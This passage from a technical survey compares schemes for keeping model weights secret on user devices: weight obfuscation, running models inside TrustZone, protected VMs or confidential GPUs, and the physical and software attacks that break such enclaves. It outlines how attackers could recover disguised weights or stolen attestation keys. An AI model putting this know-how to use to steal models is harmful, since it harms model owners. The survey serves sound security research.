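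This makes some weights more likely than others. If a layer had a single weight w, its disguised value would be ws/q, with s and q drawn from that range. That value would have a 10% chance of exceeding 5 in size if w were 1, and a 75% chance if w were 10. An attacker who sees a value above 5 in size therefore learns something about w, even though both weights are possible. Mao and colleagues prove that any weights could have produced the disguised ones, but this doesn't support their conclusion that the attacker has learned nothing.

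This leak may be of little practical use for large matrices. Switching to arithmetic modulo a prime would remove it, but the GPU could no longer apply a ReLU, because wrapping around the modulus does not preserve a number's sign.

Attention blocks break the assumption of independent masks. A transformer adds the input of each attention block to its output, so both need the same mask N. Two of the disguised matrices in the block are N⁻¹W_vS and S⁻¹W_oN, where S is another mask. An attacker can multiply them to cancel S:

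(N⁻¹W_vS)(S⁻¹W_oN) = N⁻¹(W_vW_o)N.

The remaining mask leaves some properties of W_vW_o unchanged, including the sum of its diagonal entries. For example, if W_vW_o has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and N has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the attacker sees a matrix with rows (−2, −4) and (3, 7). The diagonal entries of both W_vW_o and the matrix the attacker sees add up to 5.

In BERT-Base, the masks for one attention block contain about 688,000 numbers, while the block's four weight matrices contain about 2.36 million. If the masks and weights have the same numerical precision, the masks are too small for perfect secrecy.

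#### The conversion matrices

The conversion matrices for non-linear steps leak far more. Mao and colleagues define the second one as

M₂ = (Q⁻¹π₂ ⊗ R₃)π₄,

where π₂ and π₄ are secret shuffles and R₃ is a matrix of random positive numbers. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the first matrix with a copy of the second, multiplied by that entry.

Each column of M₂ therefore combines one column of Q⁻¹ with one column of R₃. If these are (2, 3) and (0.2, 0.5), the combined column is (0.4, 1.0, 0.6, 1.5). The attacker can see that the second half is 1.5 times the first, so the column of Q⁻¹ must be a multiple of (2, 3). The shuffle π₄ does not prevent this, because it only changes the order of the columns.

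Repeating this for every column gives Q⁻¹ up to the order and lengths of its columns. Comparing columns of M₂ that contain the same column of R₃ then gives the relative lengths, which leaves only the order and one overall factor unknown. Neither matters much, because the order only renumbers the network's internal features, in the same way on both sides of the ReLU, and a positive factor passes through a ReLU unchanged.

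The attacker can use the recovered masks to undo the obfuscation of every layer between two ReLUs. The first layer's input mask and the last layer's output mask stay in the enclave, so the attacker would have to recover those two layers separately, for example by training them on the model's outputs. The attack would not need a public base model.

Mao and colleagues list M₁ and M₂ among what the attacker sees. They argue that the fresh random numbers in these matrices hide the masks, but the numbers in R₃ multiply whole copies of a column and leave its proportions visible. The attack follows from the published formulas, and an implementation might differ from them. Mao and colleagues compared the statistics of disguised and original weights, and measured speed, accuracy, preparation time and storage. They did not report trying to steal the weights, a test that might have revealed the problem.

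### SLIM: mixing columns with reflections

SLIM, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also reduces exchanges with the enclave by letting disguised activations pass through several layers in a row. Wang, Guan and colleagues combine repeated shuffles with a form of covering that they call T-Way Mixing. It uses block-diagonal Householder matrices, which divide the columns into blocks and apply a reflection to each block. For a secret vector u, the reflection is

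H = I − 2uuᵀ / |u|²,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. Applying the same reflection twice restores the original, so the enclave can use H for both disguise and recovery.

With u = (1, 2), the reflection turns two columns w₁ and w₂ into 0.6w₁ − 0.8w₂ and −0.8w₁ − 0.6w₂. The columns (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, −2) from the earlier examples become (4, −4.4, 2.8) and (−7, −5.8, −0.4). For the input X = (1, 2, 1), the GPU returns −2 and −19. The enclave applies the reflection again and gets the correct outputs:

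- 0.6 × (−2) − 0.8 × (−19) = 14
- −0.8 × (−2) − 0.6 × (−19) = 13

Reflections greatly reduce the computation needed to mix many columns. Undoing a reflection takes about two multiplications per output number regardless of block size, while GroupCover needs 32 for groups of 32. Two rounds of reflections on blocks of 32, with a suitable shuffle in between, could mix all 768 columns of a matrix with about four multiplications per output number.

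Wang, Guan and colleagues say that evaluations demonstrate SLIM's "robust security guarantees". Evaluations can show that particular attacks fail, but a guarantee against other attacks would need a proof. If SLIM relies only on reflections and shuffles, that proof could not show perfect secrecy, because the key would be too small. Each round of reflections on 768 columns uses 768 secret numbers, so even ten rounds would give a key far smaller than the matrix.

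Reflections also preserve lengths and angles, so if SLIM mixed only the columns, every row of the matrix would keep its length and its angle to every other row. In the example, the first row changes from (8, 1) to (4, −7), but its squared length stays 65. An attacker could use a standard calculation to find the combination of reflections and rotations that best turns the disguised rows into the public ones.

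SLIM probably mixes the rows as well, since each layer has to accept the previous layer's disguised output. This would change the rows' lengths and the angles between them. The matrix's singular values, the strengths of the components that singular value decomposition finds, would stay the same, but these 768 numbers alone would help an attacker much less.

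## Running the whole model inside protected hardware

So far, no scheme for disguising weights combines fast recovery with a sound proof that the weights stay secret. A company can avoid this problem by never letting the weights leave protected memory, even in disguise. The main processor is too slow to run a large model alone, so these designs also bring an accelerator inside the protected boundary. On a phone, this is usually the neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built for neural network arithmetic. The company doesn't have to retrain or alter the model, but it depends entirely on the hardware to keep the weights from the device's owner.

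### TZ-LLM: secure memory that grows on demand

TZ-LLM runs a language model in the secure world of Arm's TrustZone. Wang and colleagues, who developed it and are not the group behind ArrowCloak, started from a simple design that sets up the secure memory anew for each request. This leaves the phone's memory free for other apps between requests, but it is slow. For Llama-3-8B at 8 bits per weight, Wang and colleagues measured these delays before the model could start on a prompt:

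| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Starting the software and preparing the tokenizer | 2.31 |
| Clearing an unbroken stretch of memory for the weights | 4.18 |
| Reading the encrypted weights from flash storage | 4.05 |
| Decrypting them | 0.89 |
| Reserving memory for intermediate results | 0.17 |
| Total | 11.60 |

The CPU then took 165 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. The NPU can do this 12.5 times as fast, in about 13 seconds, but the 11.6 seconds of preparation would nearly double the wait.

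TZ-LLM uses the NPU and does most of the preparation while the model is already running:

1. The phone stores the weights in encrypted form. The secure operating system gives the decryption key only to the program that runs the model.
2. When a request arrives, the secure world asks the ordinary operating system for a block of memory right next to the memory it already holds. It checks the address it gets, because TrustZone can only protect unbroken stretches and an attacker may control the ordinary system.
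3. The ordinary file system copies encrypted weights straight into the new block. The secure world then locks the block and decrypts the weights inside it.
4. The chip prepares later layers while it computes earlier ones, which is possible because a model uses its layers in a fixed order. If several tasks compete for the CPU, computation goes first, followed by the loading task whose weights the model will need soonest.
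5. After the answer, the secure world returns memory to the phone, starting with the last layers. If the phone has memory to spare, the first layers stay in place so that the next request can start at once.

Starting from a saved copy of the initialised software also removes most of the first delay in the table.

Other apps also need the NPU, for example to recognise objects in photos, so the normal and secure worlds have to share it. The NPU's ordinary driver and the system code it depends on come to about 60,000 lines, which is a lot of code to trust with the weights. Switching the NPU between two complete drivers would also take 32 milliseconds each time. Wang and colleagues therefore left scheduling and power management to the ordinary driver and wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only launches jobs and handles their completion. Before each secure job, the secure driver blocks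 the normal world's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and then gives the NPU access to secure memory. If these steps happened in a different order, a job that an attacker had started earlier might be able to read the weights.

Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip and 16 GB of memory. They ran four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on chat, summarisation and app-control tasks.

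| Compared with | Time to first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The simple secure design, on the CPU | 76% to 91% shorter | 1% to 23% higher |
| An unprotected model loaded from flash | 5% to 28% longer | 1% to 5% lower |

The comparison is less favourable if the unprotected model is already in memory. In that case, Wang and colleagues report that TZ-LLM's overhead on the time to first token was 8% to 21% for two benchmarks, but 2.5 to 3.7 times for the third, which had shorter prompts. A short prompt takes little computation, so the user still has to wait for most of the loading. Keeping more layers in secure memory shortens the wait but leaves less memory for other apps.

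TZ-LLM is less suited to mixture-of-experts models, because it loads all of a model's weights and these models use only some of them for each token. It also needs about 100 lines of changes to the phone's secure operating system. That is a small amount of code, but only the phone's maker could add it, so an app developer could not deploy TZ-LLM alone.

### ASGARD: an NPU for a protected virtual machine

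*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the model in a protected virtual machine instead of TrustZone's secure world. It builds on pKVM, the small hypervisor that isolates Android's protected virtual machines. It works on existing Arm chips, and the protected memory doesn't have to be contiguous. The virtual machine runs Linux, so it can use the NPU manufacturer's driver without changes.

ASGARD extends the hypervisor so that the virtual machine can control the NPU directly. The hypervisor enforces three rules:

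- Only the hypervisor can change the tables that determine which memory the processor and each device can reach.
- Only one virtual machine can use the NPU at a time.
- The hypervisor resets the NPU whenever it changes hands, so that no weights remain inside.

The company delivers the model using attestation, in which an enclave uses a secret key to sign a statement about what code it is running. The company's server checks the statement and then sends the weights over an encrypted connection. The virtual machine later encrypts the weights with its own key and stores them on the device.

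Moon and colleagues tested ASGARD on a close relative of the chip used for TZ-LLM. For MobileNetV1, a small image network, protection added 2.01% to the running time. ASGARD was 4.3 times as fast as their simulation of ShadowNet, which scales, masks and shuffles weights. It was still 1.4 times as fast as the simulation when they removed all the obfuscation and left only the switching between the enclave and the accelerator for every linear layer. For this network, the switching alone therefore took more time than all of ASGARD's protection.

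ASGARD also loses time to switching when the NPU doesn't support an operation and the CPU has to run it. Each time, the virtual machine has to exit, handing control to the main system and then taking it back. For one half of a small transformer, this added 34% to the running time. Moon and colleagues reordered the calculation so that the CPU could run several of these operations together, which cut the exits from 38 to 20 and the overhead to 3.3%.

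All six networks tested were small, and the virtual machine had only 512 MB of memory, so the 2.01% figure may not carry over to large language models. Wang and colleagues considered using a similar hypervisor design to protect TZ-LLM's memory but decided against it. In their measurements, the hypervisor slowed other apps by 2.0% on average and by up to 9.8% for as long as the protection was on. TZ-LLM slowed them by up to 6.7%, but only while the model was processing a prompt. Neither group ran the same language model under both designs.

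### Protected GPUs and neural processors

Confidential computing on GPUs does the same for much larger models. NVIDIA introduced it with the H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, and kept it in later generations. In this mode, the GPU blocks outside access to its memory and exchanges encrypted data with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the H100 shipped in 2023, and by 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were promoting confidential computing for AI in their clouds. Google announced protected clusters of H100s in May 2025.

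In 2026, GPUs that can run a whole model in protected memory are still mainly a technology for servers. Papers on obfuscation leave them out because phones, desktop computers and cars, the devices those papers cover, have GPUs without a protected mode. A machine with a protected GPU can keep the weights in protected memory and doesn't need to disguise them. Such GPUs could also suit a company that installs its model on a customer's own server, as long as the customer can't break the protection.

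Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *SecNPU*, propose a separate NPU that would also resist some physical attacks. They trust only the processor chips, not the memory or the wires between them. The NPU encrypts everything it writes to its memory, using a secret key, the memory address and a counter that goes up with each write. It also stores a code with the data to detect tampering. If an attacker restores an old copy of the data, the check fails because the counter has changed. In simulations, the design ran language models 1.51 times as fast as one that leaves these checks to the CPU. The protection made the NPU 1.63% larger and increased its power consumption by 6.6%. These increases are small, but the design requires a new chip, so it could not protect devices that people already own.

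### Attacks on memory outside the processor

Papers on obfuscation generally assume that the device's owner cannot break into the enclave, and keeping the whole model inside requires the same assumption. This is a strong assumption on phones because TrustZone blocks the normal world from accessing secure memory but doesn't require the chip to encrypt it. An attacker might therefore read the weights from the wires between the processor and its memory, or use a cold-boot attack to recover data that briefly remains in the memory chips after the power goes off.

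Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks for this reason and leave the problem to future hardware. ASGARD does not address physical attacks either. In a presentation of their work, Moon and colleagues name malicious device owners as the adversary, but their security analysis covers only software attacks, even though every owner has physical access to the device. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture can encrypt the memory of protected virtual machines, but Moon and colleagues knew of no hardware that supported it when they wrote their paper.

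Reading a phone's memory this way is still difficult because manufacturers usually solder the memory in place or stack it on top of the processor, which leaves few wires within reach. But because the memory is not encrypted, someone who does reach those wires can read the data.

Server processors with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP encrypt protected memory, but researchers have bypassed the encryption using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Intel (2025) describes two such attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and also works with the newer DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, describes another attack on DDR5 servers.

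| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted data |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards new data before the memory stores it |

The equipment for these attacks is cheap. SecurityWeek puts the Battering RAM device at $50, and The Hacker News (2025) puts the TEE.fail device at under $1,000. The parts for DDRop cost $159. The attacks generally also require control of the machine's system software, as Schneier (2025) notes for TEE.fail in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

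WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that encrypting the same data at the same address always gives the same result. If the data has only a few possible values, an attacker can compile a dictionary that links each encrypted version to its original. This would probably not work directly on most weights, because the encryption handles 16 bytes at a time, and 16 one-byte weights have far too many possible combinations to list.

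The greater danger to a model is the theft of attestation keys. A device owner with such a key could falsely attest that an ordinary program is running in an enclave, and the company's server would then send that program the weights. TEE.fail also showed that stolen keys let AI programs run on a GPU without NVIDIA's protection and still pass the attestation check.

DDRop exploits a different weakness: the processor can check that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is the latest version. When the interposer discards a write, the old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this on TDX to make the processor keep memory tables they had prepared, which gave them access to any physical address and let them read the memory of a protected virtual machine.

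According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), designers left out the check for old data so they could cover the large amounts of memory that cloud servers use. The first version of SGX did have this check, but it only had a small memory to protect. The change that made room for a language model in an SGX enclave therefore also made this attack possible.

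### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD say that their products are not meant to withstand these physical attacks. Intel says that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it did not register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5 servers. AMD says in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that a microcode update could not fix Intel's memory encryption.

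Intel suggests using a mode on newer Xeon processors that checks the integrity of encrypted memory, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM. But in DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge the attestation of a virtual machine they controlled even with TDX's integrity mode on. A company that sends its weights to any machine whose attestation passes verification would still lose them to such an attacker.

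Intel also recommends checking who controls a machine before trusting it. This can work for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with guarded buildings and then worry mainly about rogue employees or tampering during delivery. The check doesn't help a company that ships its model to users, because the possible attacker controls the machine. The user has system access, can open the case and has as much time as necessary.

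De Meulemeester and colleagues say that people need not worry about DDRop on everyday laptops and phones because it targets cloud servers. This is reassuring for users who want to protect their own data, but it matters less to a company that wants to protect its model from those users, since most of their devices have no large encrypted enclave to attack.

### Attacks through software

Some attacks don't require anyone to open the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can break SEV-SNP by redirecting memory traffic inside an AMD processor, so that the chip's security processor completes its start-up checks without setting up important protections. The attacker can then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines, or forge their attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another AMD attack, in which privileged software recovers a protected virtual machine's data from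 traces in the processor's cache. AMD registered a vulnerability for SKYFALL, which Intel did not do for WireTap and Battering RAM.

Side channels reveal information indirectly, for example through timing or the order in which a program uses memory. AMD's *TDXRay* summarises research that traces memory use in Intel's protected virtual machines, in some cases down to single cache lines. AMD considers such techniques known and outside what its own protection covers. These techniques should mainly reveal the sizes of the layers and little about the weights, because multiplying by a matrix normally means reading all its entries in a fixed order, whatever their values.

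TZ-LLM also reveals the sizes of its weight matrices and the duration of NPU jobs to the ordinary operating system. Wang and colleagues knew of no public case of anyone using a side channel to steal a language model's weights from a device.

Other side channels depend on the values in memory and are more dangerous. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts model weights by observing encrypted memory. AMD has since added Ciphertext Hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading a protected virtual machine's encrypted memory. TEE.fail bypasses Ciphertext Hiding because the interposer reads the data from the wires.

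ASGARD may have a similar weakness. The main system delivers the NPU's completion signals to the virtual machine, so an attacker could send one too early and make the next step use incomplete results. If these happened to be all ones, for example, multiplying by them might pass raw weights on to the next layer. Moon and colleagues think it would be hard to steal the whole model this way, and suggest that the hypervisor could check whether each signal is genuine.

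Manufacturers can often fix flaws in software or firmware, but a device's owner may prefer not to install the fix. A company can refuse to send weights to a device with outdated firmware. But if the device already holds the weights, the owner can keep it offline until someone publishes a suitable attack. Every customer usually gets the same model, so it takes only one successful owner to expose its weights.

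### What a broken enclave gives away

A device owner who can read the enclave's memory can undo any of the disguises without a statistical attack or a public base model, because the disguised weights are already on the GPU and the enclave holds the keys that reverse them. TEESlice doesn't disguise any weights, but the same access would expose the slices that hold all its private knowledge.

The keys are also small enough for a slow leak to expose them. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a side channel leaking one kilobyte per second would reveal ArrowCloak's key to the owner in ten seconds, but take about 20 minutes to reveal the matrix directly.

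Keeping the whole model inside the enclave doesn't avoid this problem if the device stores an encrypted copy. In TZ-LLM, one short key decrypts the entire file. But this design fails only if someone breaks the enclave, whereas obfuscation also fails if someone finds the pattern used to disguise the weights.

Refreshing the keys would not help once the owner has read one complete set, because that set decodes the matching view of the weights.

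## What protection costs in speed and accuracy

Obfuscation is only worthwhile if it is much faster than running the whole model in an enclave. Most schemes are, but researchers compare them with different baselines, so published running times range from less than a tenth of the baseline to almost five times it. Reversing the obfuscation and transferring data usually take much longer than the GPU's multiplications. Most schemes lose little or no accuracy, because the enclave can reverse the obfuscation almost exactly.

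### Where the time goes

Each request involves up to five kinds of work: obfuscation in the enclave, data transfer, GPU computation, recovery and the non-linear steps.

Two groups timed these phases for ArrowCloak. Wang and colleagues ran whole models on a desktop with an early SGX enclave. Zhou and colleagues timed a single block of BERT-Base on a 768-token input, for both ArrowCloak and their own extended scheme. Their enclave program ran in Python and exchanged data with the GPU program through sockets, a general-purpose channel between programs.

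| Phase | ArrowCloak, whole models | ArrowCloak, one block | Extended scheme, one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | – | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Data transfer | 19.8% | 42.2% | 34.5% |
| GPU computation | 16.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Non-linear steps in the enclave | 23.2% | – | – |
| Recovery | 40.7% | 49.9% | 49.5% |

A dash marks a phase that the group did not report separately. The GPU does most of the arithmetic but takes only a small part of the total time, so a faster GPU would hardly help. Even an infinitely fast one would cut the time in the first column by only 16%.

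Recovery takes longer than its small number of multiplications would suggest. Zhou and colleagues timed individual operations on one 768 × 768 layer, which the GPU multiplied in about 0.23 milliseconds. Undoing column scaling in the enclave took 0.87 milliseconds, and undoing a shuffle took 4.12 milliseconds, although a shuffle involves no arithmetic. Undoing pair mixing, which amounts to two rounds of shuffling and scaling, took 11.61 milliseconds. The enclave has to read and write every number in the result, which probably takes longer than the arithmetic.

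Disguising the weights accounts for only part of ArrowCloak's 40.7%. Slalom, which masks activations but leaves the weights readable, took 30% to 33% less time than ArrowCloak in the same tests. The rest of the recovery time may be spent removing the activation masks, which both systems have to do.

Transfer time depends on how often data crosses the enclave's boundary. In tests of Soter by Shen and colleagues, these crossings took 2% of the total time for VGG19, which has few layers, and 17% for the much deeper ResNet-152. Soter also keeps in the enclave a fifth of the layers it could send to the GPU, and computation in the enclave took 56% to 68% of the total time across six models. Moving only a few layers to the GPU did not reliably help. For VGG19, sending out 20% of the eligible operations was sometimes slower than sending out 10%, because the extra crossings outweighed the gain.

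Amulet moves data between the enclave and the GPU only twice per request, but the GPU must do more computation. Each ReLU requires four extra matrix multiplications and two Kronecker products. Mao and colleagues found that this was still 1.5 to 3 times as fast as sending the data to the enclave to compute the ReLU, though the advantage shrank as the inputs grew.

### How much depends on the prototype

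The two sets of ArrowCloak timings differ by a factor of about fifteen. Zhou and colleagues measured 923 milliseconds for one block, which would come to about 11 seconds for BERT-Base's 12 blocks. Wang and colleagues measured 0.73 seconds for all of GPT2-Base, which has blocks of the same size. Longer inputs may explain some of the difference, but overhead from Python and sockets probably explains much of it.

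The extended scheme took 903 milliseconds per block, 2% less than ArrowCloak, but probably only because its data transfers happened to be faster. They took 312 milliseconds, compared with ArrowCloak's 390, although both schemes should send about the same amount of data. Obfuscation took 139 milliseconds, compared with ArrowCloak's 67. With equal transfer times, the extended scheme would have been about 6% slower. That is still a small slowdown to accept if its row and column mixing turns out to be secure.

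### Three baselines for the same running time

ArrowCloak needed 6.39 seconds for one input to GPT2-XL, the largest model in Wang and colleagues' speed tests. This can sound fast or slow, depending on the comparison:

- Running the whole model in the enclave took 23.29 seconds, so ArrowCloak saved 73% of the time.
- Slalom took 4.34 seconds, so disguising the weights added 47%.
- Wang and colleagues give no time for an unprotected GPU. If it took only as long as ArrowCloak's GPU phase, ArrowCloak would be about six times as slow.

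A company can decide between obfuscating the model and running all of it in an enclave by comparing the two directly. Comparing obfuscation with Slalom isolates the overhead of the obfuscation itself, and comparing it with an unprotected GPU comes closest to measuring what a user would notice.

A method can therefore be almost as fast as Slalom and still be much slower than unprotected inference. TSQP took 1% to 2% longer than Slalom, because the enclave only multiplies the results by a secret scale. But Mao and colleagues cite a fourteenfold slowdown for Slalom on ResNet-18, compared with unprotected inference. If the same slowdown applied to the machine and model used to test TSQP, TSQP would also take about 14 times as long as unprotected inference.

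The table below gives the published results as running time divided by the baseline's running time, so a value below 1 means the system was faster than its baseline. The table also includes *SecureInfer* (2025), a system that keeps sensitive parts of a customised LLaMA-2 model in an SGX enclave and sends heavy matrix operations to the GPU.

| System | Relative running time | Baseline | Hardware |
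|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowCloak | 1.42 to 1.50 | Slalom | Core i7-8700, GTX 1080 |
| ShadowNet | 1.34 to 1.39 | Slalom | Core i7-8700, GTX 1080 |
| TSQP | 1.01 to 1.02 | Slalom | Core i7-8700, GTX 1080 |
| Extended scheme | 0.98 | ArrowCloak | Python enclave program, GPU |
| LoRO | 1.49 | Apparently an unprotected model | – |
| GroupCover, according to Zhang and colleagues | 1.19 | "Model unprotected scheme" | – |
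| GroupCover, according to Zheng and colleagues | 1.78 | Enclave and GPU pipeline | – |
| ConvShatter | 1.40 | Enclave and GPU pipeline | – |
| Soter | 0.23 to 0.83 | Whole model in the enclave | Xeon E3-1280 V6, RTX 2080 Ti |
| SecureInfer | 0.21 at best | Whole model in the enclave | SGX processor, GPU |
| Amulet | 2.8 to 4.8 | Unprotected GPU | Core i7-10870H, RTX 2070 Super |
| SLIM | 0.07 at best | Earlier obfuscation schemes | – |

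A dash means the result was published without naming the machine used. Systems can be ranked fairly only on results from the same experiment. Wang and colleagues compared three systems with Slalom. TSQP was the fastest of the three, but attackers can recover models protected by any of the three. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, ConvShatter was faster than GroupCover.

Even the baseline slowdown, from running the whole model inside an enclave, varies widely between studies. Shen and colleagues found that this took up to 36 times as long as running the model on an unprotected GPU. Xiong and colleagues, who developed LoRO, report 112 times. They attribute a hundredfold delay to paging, the movement of data in and out of secure memory when it does not all fit.

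This helps explain why LoRO's reported times make it 75 times as fast as full enclosure, while ArrowCloak was only 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast. Both methods add low-rank masks that take similar work to remove, so the masks are unlikely to account for the gap. A company whose model fits into secure memory is unlikely to get a 75-fold gain.

Wang, Guan and colleagues report that SLIM is up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier obfuscation schemes. A large gain is plausible, because SLIM lets activations pass through several disguised layers before they return to the enclave. However, the gain on a typical model could be much smaller.

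Amulet's figures leave out the time spent preparing masks. It needs new masks for every request, and preparing them took 0.7 seconds for BERT-Base and GPT-2 small, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for three image networks. A device can prepare masks in advance only if it has enough idle time. For GPT-2 small, the preparation alone takes about as long as a complete ArrowCloak request did on Wang and colleagues' machine.

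Amulet also needs more storage, because it turns every non-linear step into several large matrices. ResNet-18 grew from 43 to 56 MB, but ResNet-152 tripled, from 223 to 677 MB. This data stays in ordinary memory, so it does not use up the enclave's memory, but it would be a burden on a phone.

### The dispute over GroupCover

Zhang and colleagues, who developed GroupCover, report an overhead of 19%. Zheng and colleagues measured GroupCover's speed when they compared it with their own ConvShatter. On AlexNet, GroupCover processed on average 0.56 times as many images per second as the baseline, so each image took 1.78 times as long, an overhead of 78%.

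The baselines may be more similar than they seem. Zheng and colleagues used a pipeline with an enclave and a GPU as their baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared GroupCover with a "model unprotected scheme", which could mean an ordinary GPU or a scheme like Slalom that offloads the layers without protecting the weights.

The second reading fits better with other results. Like Slalom, GroupCover masks the activations and runs the non-linear steps in the enclave, but it also has to undo the covering. If Slalom alone can be 14 times as slow as an unprotected GPU, a total overhead of 19% would be surprising. An addition of 19% to Slalom's running time is more believable, though still low compared with ArrowCloak's 42% to 50%.

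If the baseline was an unprotected GPU, the conflict is worse, because Zheng and colleagues' baseline already included the overhead of using an enclave. Relative to an unprotected GPU, the overhead they measured would be even larger.

The choice of network could explain much of the remaining gap. Undoing the covering takes the same work for every output number, but the work of computing that number varies by layer. A 3 × 3 filter needs 2,304 multiplications over 256 channels, but only 27 over the three colour channels of a picture. With filters covered in groups of 16, undoing the covering takes 16 multiplications per output number, which is 0.7% of the filter's work in the 256-channel layer and 59% in the three-channel layer. Zheng and colleagues' throughput table covers only AlexNet on small pictures, so an average over larger networks could well be lower.

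The same enclave work also adds a larger percentage overhead when the GPU is faster. Zheng and colleagues' baseline processed about 8,000 images per second, or one every 0.125 milliseconds, and GroupCover added 0.094 milliseconds per image, an overhead of about 75%. On a GPU that took 0.5 milliseconds per image, the same delay would add 19%.

A third measurement suggests that mask preparation matters too. Sun and colleagues, who developed TensorShield, ran GroupCover with ResNet-18 on the HiKey960, a development board with a mobile chip. They compared it with Occlumency, which runs the whole model in the enclave.

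| Picture size | Whole model in the enclave | GroupCover | TensorShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.299 s | 0.926 s | 0.124 s |
| 128 × 128 | 1.368 s | 1.083 s | 0.628 s |
| 224 × 224 | 3.821 s | Out of secure memory | 0.863 s |

For the smallest images, GroupCover took three times as long as running the whole model inside the trusted execution environment. Masking the activations took 0.403 seconds of that time, and reversing the obfuscation took 0.049 seconds. The measured overhead would be much lower if a test prepared the masks beforehand and left out the time this took.

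All three groups also had their own designs to promote. Zhang and colleagues had reason to report a low overhead for GroupCover, and the other two groups had reason to report a high one. Developers usually know how to tune their own system better than competitors do, and settings such as group size directly affect recovery time. Zheng and colleagues' preprint is also unfinished, so its figures deserve less weight. The 19% figure may be accurate under Zhang and colleagues' test conditions, but it is a poor guide to small networks or mobile hardware.

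### Where accuracy is lost

In theory, shuffling, scaling, masking and covering can all be undone exactly, so they should not change a model's answers. Tests mostly confirm this. Shen and colleagues found no accuracy loss for Soter, Xiong and colleagues report none for LoRO, and ConvShatter matched the original model's accuracy in all twelve combinations of network and dataset that Zheng and colleagues tested.

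Computers round numbers, and adding a large mask increases the rounding error. Suppose a computer keeps seven significant digits and the correct result is 0.1234567. After the enclave adds a mask of 1,000, the computer stores 1000.123. Subtracting the mask leaves 0.123, which is missing the last four digits. A 16-bit format keeps only about three digits, so the entire result would be lost. Designers therefore have to limit the size of the masks or use more precise numbers, which need more memory.

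Scaling can also produce numbers too large for the format. Shen and colleagues never saw this happen in their experiments, but Soter can detect an infinite result and replace the secret multiplier with a smaller one.

Mao and colleagues measured rounding errors in Amulet. The final outputs of image networks differed from the originals by at most a few ten-thousandths, and every predicted category stayed the same. Errors accumulate in larger models, reaching 0.017 for GPT-2 XL, but normalisation layers reduce them. Within one transformer block, the error fell from 5.29 after attention to 0.005 after the next normalisation.

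They therefore added another normalisation layer at the end of the GPT-2 models, which brought the error below one millionth. Part of this improvement may only reflect smaller outputs, since dividing all outputs by the same number shrinks the errors too. The extra layer does not change which output is largest, so a classifier gives the same answer, but it would change the output probabilities, and a language model that samples words from those probabilities would generate text differently.

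Fixed-point schemes such as Slalom and ShadowNet compute with integers, so only the initial rounding reduces accuracy. In Slalom, the loss was less than 0.5%.

Schemes that change the weights lose accuracy for a different reason. TSQP trains the model to differ from its public base, and TEESlice trains small private additions to a public model. Mao and colleagues compared both with Amulet, which keeps the original weights.

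| Network and dataset | Unprotected | Amulet | TSQP | TEESlice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.18% | 82.18% | 81.78% | 84.72% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 90.14% | 90.14% | 89.98% | 91.50% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.27% | 95.27% | 94.75% | 93.45% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 55.63% | 55.63% | 55.41% | 60.11% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 72.50% | 72.50% | 72.08% | 72.54% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.68% | 74.68% | 74.19% | 71.53% |

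TSQP lost only 0.16 to 0.52 percentage points of accuracy, but it did not stop the ArrowMatch attack. These results do not show how much accuracy a company would have to give up to get meaningfully better protection by moving its weights further from the public model's.

TEESlice's effect on accuracy varied more, from a gain of 4.48 points to a loss of 3.15, because it depends on how well the public model suits the task. eNNclave takes a cruder approach, replacing some of the private weights with public ones. In Shen and colleagues' tests, this lowered VGG19's accuracy by 1% to 5.5%.

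### What the tests leave out

Most of these speed tests used desktop or laptop computers with SGX, which Intel has since removed from its chips for personal computers. Sending work to the GPU saves less time on phones, because their GPUs are slower and the enclave uses the same processor cores as ordinary apps. On the HiKey960, GroupCover's computation phase for the smallest pictures took 0.497 seconds, compared with 0.219 seconds when the enclave did everything on the CPU.

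Energy use matters on battery-powered devices, but only Sun and colleagues, among the groups covered here, report it for obfuscation. They attached a power meter to the HiKey960 and found that TensorShield used 59% less energy per prediction than GroupCover and 70% less than running the whole model in the enclave, which they attribute to shorter running times. It used 7% more than an unprotected model on the GPU. On a Raspberry Pi, where everything ran on the CPU, TensorShield used 61% more than an unprotected model.

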